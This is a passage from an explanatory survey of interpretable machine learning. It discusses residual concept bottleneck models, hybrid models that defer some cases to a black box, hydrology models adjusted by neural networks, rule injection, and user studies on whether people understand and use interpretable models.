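A correction can do harm if it changes a concept but leaves conflicting information in the side channel. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by linking the two. Their model treats the concept scores and the unnamed scores, which they call residuals, as draws from a joint normal distribution. If a person changes the concept scores from their predicted means μ_c to z_c, the expected residuals change from μ_r to

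μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

where Σ_cc describes how the concepts vary together and Σ_rc how the residuals vary with the concepts. With one concept of variance 1, one residual and a covariance of 0.6 between them, raising the concept score by 2 raises the expected residual by 1.2.

The researchers tested the model with deliberately incomplete lists containing 22 of the 112 bird concepts in CUB and 9 of the 85 concepts in AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table shows accuracy before any corrections. The first model also links its concepts to one another but has no residuals, and the second adds 20 residuals.

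| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linked concepts only | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Linked concepts and residuals | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Black box | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On the animal data, adding the residuals raised accuracy by 23 points, so about a quarter of the model's correct answers seem to depend on unnamed numbers. Even a linear classifier given the true concepts did much worse than the model with residuals, so better recognition of the nine concepts cannot explain all of the extra accuracy.

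The model's lead over the black box on birds deserves less weight, because a difference of three or four points may come from the training set-up. The black box uses no concepts, yet it scored 64.8% in this test and 68.6% in the test with the full list of bird concepts.

Marcou and colleagues also used a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's training term for corrected concepts. It mattered most with 500 residuals. Without the term, correcting the bird concepts hardly changed the accuracy, because the residuals dominated the prediction. Adding the term made accuracy rise strongly as they corrected more concepts. In the version with 20 residuals, accuracy passed 90% once every concept was correct.

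In Espinosa Zarlenga's test, corrections were still of some use even with a large side channel. But Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its information from the side channel. Marcou and colleagues leave the meaning of the residuals to future work. They also warn that a correction barely changes the residuals when the link between concepts and residuals is weak within a single image, as it can be.

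### Sending only some cases to a black box

With a side channel, every prediction may be partly opaque. In a routing model, by contrast, an interpretable component predicts some cases by itself and passes the rest to a black box. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) defines transparency as the share of cases that the interpretable component handles, which ranges from 0% for a black box to 100% for a rule list that handles every case. Lipton uses the word differently, for how well a person can understand a model.

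Wang and Lin built two versions. One uses two sets of rules, one for predicting "yes" and one for predicting "no", and leaves any case that no rule covers to the black box. The other uses a linear score with two cut-offs, predicting "yes" above the higher one and "no" below the lower one, and leaves the cases in between to the black box. Training balances the number of errors, the complexity of the readable component and the share of cases that component handles. It requires only predictions from the black box, so the owner can keep the black box's workings secret.

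They plotted accuracy against transparency for four datasets. On census data, used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, accuracy hardly fell until transparency passed 50%. When predicting delinquency from a survey of young people's exposure to violence, a hybrid whose two rules handled 80% of cases was 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.4% for the black box alone. On the shopping coupon and police search datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the rules handled more cases. There was more accuracy to lose on the coupon data, where the best black box was 77.4% accurate and the best fully interpretable model 67.8%.

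One of the census models shows why transparency can be misleading. Its two rules handled 71.6% of people, and the model was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the black box. But both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income came from the black box. One of the rules covers people with no investment gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree and a job outside technical support.

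A rule such as "low risk if oxygen saturation is above 95 and CRP is below 50" might cover 800 of the hospital's 1,000 patients. Transparency would be 80%, but the black box might still make every prediction that sends someone to intensive care. A hospital should therefore report transparency separately for patients who needed intensive care and those who did not.

### Why routing can improve accuracy

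*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) uses a small example to explain how a routing model could predict better than its black box alone. A complex model can label each square in a grid of 36 "yes" or "no", which allows 2³⁶ different models. Four larger tiles then cover the 16 squares in the middle, with a single label for each tile. That leaves 20 small squares and four tiles, so only 2²⁴ models remain. If the simpler pattern is right for the middle, the restriction lowers estimation error without raising approximation error.

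HybridCORELS searches for the most accurate short rule list that handles at least a chosen share of cases. Earlier methods searched by trial and error and often missed the transparency the user wanted. The developer can train the black box before or after the rules. Training it afterwards lets it concentrate on the cases the rules don't cover, which improved its accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 points.

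On the census data and on a task of predicting employment, the rules could handle about 70% of cases while the hybrid stayed as accurate as the black box. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, some hybrids did better than the black box. In one of them, three rules came before a random forest:

- predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with no previous crimes
- predict reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five
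- predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with one to three

The rules handled 42.7% of cases, and the model was 68.1% accurate. Ferry and colleagues had predicted that some intermediate level of transparency could be best, but their mathematical guarantee is loose and applies only if a perfect hybrid exists. It explains why an improvement is possible, but not how large it will be.

### Trees that can defer

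Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, extend routing to decision trees. Each leaf either gives a prediction or defers to the black box. In the simplest version of their method, the developer grows an ordinary CART tree and then makes a leaf defer if

(black box's error in the leaf) + λ < (error of the leaf's most common label)

where λ is the price of an unreadable prediction. Suppose that the most common label is wrong for 20% of cases in a leaf and the black box for 8%. With λ = 0.05, the leaf defers, because 13% is less than 20%. With λ = 0.15, the left side is 23% and the leaf keeps its own prediction.

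A developer could also take the black box into account while growing the tree, or search for the best possible tree. Schwartz and colleagues tried both on 15 datasets, and on average all the methods came within 0.6 points of one another. They also proved a limit on how much the more elaborate methods can gain. If the black box is equally accurate everywhere and CART has found the best tree, the gain at any level of deferral is at most R(1 − 2R), where R is the tree's error when it never defers. This is 8 points for an error of 10%, and never more than 12.5 points. The limit doesn't hold if the black box is much better in some regions than in others, and the more elaborate methods did perform better on an artificial dataset built to have this property.

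The table shows the simple version on six datasets, for settings in which the tree had to handle at least 75% of the training cases:

| Dataset | Black-box accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Test cases handled by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 96.2% | 96.2% | 85.5% |
| Breast tumours | 95.9% | 95.9% | 88.3% |
| Diabetes | 76.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 95.1% | 84.0% |
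| Radar signals | 94.4% | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Spam email | 94.7% | 83.0% | 79.8% |

The loss ranges from nothing to almost 12 points. However, the spam result reflects the features as much as the trees. To make the exact search possible, the researchers told the trees only whether each measurement was above the median, while the black box for the spam data had the full measurements. In a separate comparison, Schwartz and colleagues gave the trees the full measurements too and tuned them more carefully. The hybrid's accuracy on the spam data then averaged about 94 to 95% across the range of deferral levels, compared with about 87% in the first test.

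Another hybrid combined a decision tree with a concept bottleneck on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. The tree checks up to eight of the 112 bird concepts, then either names the species or defers to a network that works directly from the pixels. The tree named the species in 57% of photographs and left the other 43% to the network. The hybrid matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck whose final step was a network with about 60,000 parameters. In one example, two kingfishers matched on the first four concepts checked but differed on whether the back was grey. The tree then named the species of one and deferred on the other.

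The researchers describe the path through the tree as a full explanation for those 57%, in the sense that any two photographs on the same path get the same prediction. The path explains how the concept scores lead to a prediction, but another network produces those scores from the image. The researchers acknowledge that a path can describe the bird wrongly even when the predicted species is right. The concept scores on CUB often depend on the wrong part of the bird, so a person can probably follow the prediction all the way from the image for well below 57% of photographs.

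### When a network adjusts an equation

A hybrid can also combine a network with a scientific equation. Hydrologists often predict the flow of a river with a model that treats the land around it as one or more leaking buckets. A simple version has one bucket, which holds S millimetres of water. Each day, it gains rainfall P and loses evaporation E and river flow Q:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Pₜ − Eₜ − Qₜ, with Qₜ = Sₜ / k

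The parameter k describes how slowly the ground releases water. If k is 10 days and the bucket holds 50 mm, the flow that day is 5 mm. A hydrologist can check every step and account for all the water.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, examined whether letting the bucket model's parameters change every day would override the physical meaning of its equations. In their hybrid, an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory for sequences, sets the parameters using the same weather data that drive the bucket model.

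The one-bucket model shows how that could happen. Suppose that heavy rain runs straight off the surface into the river, which the equation ignores, and the measured flow is 10 mm instead of 5. The network can get the right answer by setting k to 5 for that day. In general, it can match any positive flow that the bucket can supply by choosing

kₜ = Sₜ / Qₜ

The prediction is now correct, but k no longer describes the soil, because it changes with the weather to make up for a missing process. A hydrologist who read k as a soil property would be misled, even though every line of the calculation is visible.

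Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested a hybrid of an LSTM and a bucket model on rivers in Great Britain. It predicted flow about as well as an LSTM alone and better than conventional bucket models. When they altered the structure of the hybrid's bucket model, the LSTM could compensate for the bucket model's deficiencies. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the equations in such a hybrid are right, and the researchers advise against choosing between hybrids on accuracy alone.

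The equations were still useful. With a well-tested bucket model, the network adjusted the parameters consistently, and the hybrid recovered quantities it had not been trained on. The bucket model has a variable for soil water, which an ordinary LSTM trained only on river flow lacks. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that the hybrids in their study could not outperform purely data-driven methods, and that their remaining advantage was access to these untrained variables.

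In a follow-up, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) tested how well hybrids predict extreme events. The hybrid and the LSTM performed similarly in most cases, but the hybrid had slightly smaller errors in the most extreme ones. Physical structure may therefore help most where past data are scarce.

A hydrologist can check whether the parts of such a hybrid keep their meaning by comparing its soil water estimates with independent measurements. Another check, similar to switching off a side channel, would be to fix the parameters at their average values and measure how much worse the predictions become. If accuracy dropped sharply, that would show that much of it comes from daily adjustments that nobody can explain. It would not prove that the equation is wrong, however, because some daily variation may be physically real.

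### Injecting rules into a network

Developers can also put written rules into a neural network before or during training. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, tested this with a three-layer network. They put the rules into its first layer and then trained it as usual. One task was to predict income from the census data, and the other was to find the boundaries in a DNA sequence between the parts a cell keeps and the parts it removes when it makes a protein.

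They used 70% of the data for training in the tests with ample data and 30% in those with less. They also tried injecting wrong rules:

| Training data | Rules | Income accuracy | DNA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 85.52% | 94.37% |
| 70% | correct | 85.85% | 94.65% |
| 70% | wrong | 84.13% | 92.42% |
| 30% | none | 83.62% | 91.62% |
| 30% | correct | 85.07% | 93.04% |

With ample data, correct rules improved accuracy by only about 0.3 points, or about three of the 957 test sequences on the DNA task. With less data, they improved it by about 1.4 points on both tasks, which fits the idea that knowledge is most useful when data are scarce. Wrong rules reduced accuracy by more than correct rules improved it when data were ample.

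Garouani and colleagues obtained the rules for the income task by training a decision tree on the same census data. The network could have learned everything in those rules from the table, so the gain did not come from outside knowledge. The rules may have given the network a better starting point. The DNA dataset comes with rules from human experts, so it is a better test of outside knowledge.

Garouani and colleagues describe the resulting networks as interpretable hybrids, but they did not test whether people could understand them. They examined the income model with SHAP, the post hoc method described earlier. Features that appear in the rules, such as education and investment gains, had a larger influence in the network with rules than in the one without. This suggests that the rules affected what the network learned, but a network can use the features in a rule without its predictions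 matching the rule.

The tests with wrong rules also suggest that such a network does not consistently follow the knowledge it receives. If it had followed the wrong rules closely, its accuracy on the DNA task should have fallen well below 92.42%. It probably learned to override many of them, which protects accuracy but means that a doctor could not rely on an injected rule to predict what the network would do.

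Whether a rule explains a prediction depends on how the model uses it. Wang and Lin's two income rules decided 71.6% of cases outright, so a person can check those predictions by reading the rules. In Garouani and colleagues' network, the rules influence training, but every prediction comes from the whole network. Before calling such a network readable, a developer should at least count how often its predictions contradict the rules in cases the rules cover.

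## Do people understand and use these models better?

People do not necessarily understand a short formula or a list of named concepts, or make better decisions with it, even if it looks readable. In experiments, people could predict a model's output more easily when they saw a formula with only two features, but they did not make better use of the model's advice, and seeing a formula sometimes made them less likely to correct the model's mistakes. A short formula is also of little use to someone who doesn't understand its features.

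### Predicting a model, following it and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The experiments measured separately whether participants could predict the model's output, whether they followed its good advice, and whether they corrected its bad advice.

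All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of them (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences between the groups came from the model's presentation, not from how well it predicted.

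In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction m, and gave their own estimate of the price. If u_m is the guess about the model and u_a is the final estimate, the two main measures are

simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

Participants who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error. The reported test statistic corresponds to an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups, a large effect. Participants who saw all eight coefficients had the highest error, higher even than those who saw no coefficients.

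On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so it was desirable for them to stay close to its predictions. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its coefficients. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. People with a model made smaller errors than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

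The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms an apartment had, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this prediction than those who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations.

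### Why a visible formula can distract people

The third experiment used a measure called weight of advice. Participants estimated every price before they knew that there was a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. With u₁ for the first estimate and u₂ for the revised one, the measure is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

If someone first estimates $1.0 million, sees the model predict $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5, because they moved halfway toward the prediction. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible coefficients and the eight-feature model without them. This time, seeing the coefficients also did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already considered each apartment on their own.

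Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had drawn attention away from the apartments. To test this, they showed some of the 800 people in the fourth experiment a message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, participants who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the bad predictions than those who didn't, by over a third of a standard deviation. With the message, this gap disappeared for one unusual apartment. For an even more unusual one, it shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

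Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding a model's formula until they request it. A hospital could do all three, but the study's participants were laypeople with little at stake, and a doctor might notice an unusual patient more readily than they noticed an unusual apartment.

The visible formula was very useful to the researchers themselves because they could see how much a bathroom added to the model's price estimate, and therefore what kind of apartment it would misprice. An interpretable model may therefore help someone checking it before use more than someone using it to judge individual cases.

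### Tests with teachers and property workers

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) asked 168 education workers to use models that predict whether a student will fail, and 168 property workers to use models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box. The interpretable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. The black box was a random forest, with or without a SHAP explanation. For each model, participants predicted its yes/no output for one student or house, then named the model's most important feature overall.

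Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many people who saw the decision tree named the feature at the top of the diagram as the most important, even when another feature mattered more.

These results do not establish that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each participant gave one answer per task for each model, so each group had about 160 answers, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 11 percentage points. Participants also saw how important each feature was to the model, so those with a black box already had the information they needed for the second task. That task confused some participants because they saw a single case but had to answer a question about the whole model.

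The study also compared predictive performance. Precision here is the share of correct "yes" predictions among the quarter of cases with the highest scores, which matters if a school can tutor only a quarter of its students. The table shows the models that participants saw:

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
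| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the easiest to understand. But linear regression matched the random forest on both measures in the student data, and the decision tree matched the random forest's precision in the housing data. Participants never saw the boosted-tree model, which reached 85% precision on houses, seven points above the best interpretable model.

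The two research teams seem to disagree about whether a visible formula helps people predict a model's output, but their tasks were very different. The apartment study gave people ten practice cases with feedback and a formula with only two features, then averaged their errors over ten more cases. Bell and colleagues gave no such practice, asked for a single yes/no answer, and used datasets with many more features (33 for students and 20 for houses). The worst results in the apartment study came from showing people eight coefficients, so both studies suggest that a visible formula or diagram can still be too much to take in. Only the apartment study tested whether people made better decisions.

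### Would people give up interpretability for accuracy?

People may want an interpretable model even if it does not improve decisions, for example so that they can challenge a decision. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people across seven studies how important interpretability is to them. In samples chosen to represent the US and British populations, the average rating was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were among the highest for reviewing parole and among the lowest for organising photographs.

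People rated interpretability as similarly important whether a system was 60% or 90% accurate, but they leaned towards accuracy when they had to choose between the two. In the largest study, 1,344 people moved a slider between accuracy and interpretability for five uses of AI, including allocating vaccines and hiring staff. The average response was about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral, towards accuracy, so opinions varied widely. The preference for accuracy was slightly stronger when the stakes were high, although people also rated interpretability as more important in high-stakes cases when they considered it by itself.

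The slider's design may have encouraged this preference. One end stood for a system that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate", which would be useless. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it seem more valuable.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, which spent five days comparing three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios. In two scenarios outside healthcare, they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more, partly because an explanation can help people improve their prospects. For example, a rejected job applicant could use one to prepare for the next application.

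The juries had only 36 members, but they had more time to think and chose between specific systems rather than extremes. Their votes are a good reason not to assume the public prefers accuracy in every setting. Neither study tested whether people could use the explanations they said they wanted.

### Measuring whether people understand the features

A patient who reads "high risk because CRP is above 150" learns little without knowing what CRP is or whether 150 is high. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire to measure how well people understand such features before anyone trains a model. In testing, 1,440 people rated features such as cholesterol, credit score and cancer stage.

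The scale for numerical features has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are about the feature and its measurement, such as whether the person can easily tell if a value is high or low. The other three are about its link to the outcome, such as whether it is fair for the feature to influence the prediction. Categorical features have a similar scale with nine statements. A feature's score is its average rating, ideally from the people who will read the explanations, since doctors and patients will understand different features.

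The scale measures how well people think they understand a feature, without testing whether they are right. It also mixes understanding with approval. Suppose a patient rates CRP 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 on the first five statements, which cover understanding, and 5 on the other three because a doctor once called it important. The overall average is 3.5, above the midpoint of the scale, although the average for understanding is 2.6. When a focus-group member suggested asking about fairness and bias, the researchers replied that these were not part of understanding, yet the final scale includes a statement about fairness.

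### Choosing features that people understand

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, then used the scores to choose features. Their method first finds the ten features that are most useful for prediction, then keeps the five that people rated as easiest to understand. They compared this with simply keeping the five most useful features. One dataset was about customers leaving a phone company, and the other about using medical measurements to tell whether someone smokes. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two classes:

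| Data and model | Five most useful features | Five easier features | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% | −1.48 |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% | +0.21 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% | −0.48 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% | −0.21 |

The loss was at most 1.5 points, but the scores came from only 54 people, with about 14 ratings per feature. Nobody outside the research team judged the explanations.

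In a larger follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected about 30 ratings per feature from people and trained random forests on both datasets. Choosing features that were easier to understand changed balanced accuracy by no more than 0.14 points. In the smoking data, for example, age and weight replaced two blood measurements, GTP and creatinine.

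The researchers turned SHAP values into short written explanations. When 59 people rated these on a scale from 10 to 50, the explanations with easier features scored 1.03 points higher for phone customers and 0.08 points higher for smoking, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with easier features in 185 of 300 comparisons for phone customers and 200 of 300 for smoking, both significantly more than half.

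These two results are compatible, because a direct comparison can reveal a small preference that separate ratings miss. People also differed a lot in how generously they rated explanations. But people can find an explanation clearer without understanding the model, and Rossberg and colleagues recommend testing comprehension next. The models were black boxes, so the experiment tested post hoc explanations rather than interpretable models.

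The small changes in accuracy are differences between models that each use five features. In the smoking data, a random forest that used all 24 features had an average balanced accuracy of 83.1%, compared with about 75.5% for both five-feature models. Limiting the model to five features therefore lowered accuracy by over seven points, far more than choosing features that people understood did. In the phone customer data, the five-feature models did at least as well as an untuned random forest with all 19 features.

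### How metadata can make features clearer or more confusing

Some features with familiar names scored poorly. In the 54-person study, "hearing (left)" was the hardest medical feature to understand, and "partner" was the hardest phone-company feature. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people did not know what the values meant. If so, a better data dictionary could make the model easier to understand without changing its predictions. For example, the hospital could replace "CRP" with "C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation" and add the unit and normal range.

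One of the study's sample explanations gave a customer's tenure as 6,487.79 without a unit. A reader could easily understand the word "tenure" but could not tell whether the number meant hours or days.

Preparing data for a model can also make a clear feature confusing. Many algorithms need a category such as contract type split into several yes/no columns. An explanation may then show that a customer's contract "is not One year" instead of which contract the customer has. Rossberg and colleagues gave each new column the score of the original feature, so their method did not account for this extra difficulty. Recombining the columns before writing the explanation would make it easier to read but less faithful to what the model used.

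The same problem can affect features created from outside knowledge. The column for fever with a runny nose, described earlier, is easy to understand. The product of CRP and age may improve a linear model just as much, but few people know whether a value of 9,000 is high. When a language model or an expert adds such a feature, the analyst should ask the intended readers whether they understand the new feature, even if they understand the columns it came from.

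Familiar features can still have confusing coefficients. The eight-feature apartment model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, because it already included the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this may have made some people doubt the model.

### Can people correct a concept model?

Concept bottleneck models rely on people to notice a wrong concept score and correct it. Espinosa Zarlenga lists three common ways to evaluate these models: the accuracy of the final predictions, the accuracy of the concept scores, and whether predictions improve when the model receives the true concepts. Researchers can calculate all three without having anyone use the model. In the simulated corrections described earlier, for example, the new values came from the dataset's labels.

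A real person might overlook the wrong score or replace a correct one. On CUB, the bird dataset, crowd workers agreed with the standard species-level labels less often than the models did. At the rates given earlier, someone who marked all 112 concepts in a photograph would differ from the standard labels on about 20, and a model would differ on about six.

The person could be right about the photograph in many of those cases. But the final classifier learned from the standard labels, so accurate corrections might still make its prediction worse. Simulations that copy the standard labels cannot detect this problem. The problem should be smaller for the individually rated knee X-rays, although two radiologists might rate the same image differently.

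Researchers could test this directly by showing radiologists the same X-rays with a black box's prediction, with a concept model's prediction, and with concept scores that they can edit. They would compare the radiologists' edits to the scores with other experts' ratings, and the final diagnoses with the results of a later examination. The test should include cases that the model gets wrong, because the apartment experiments found that people can understand a model better without getting better at correcting it.
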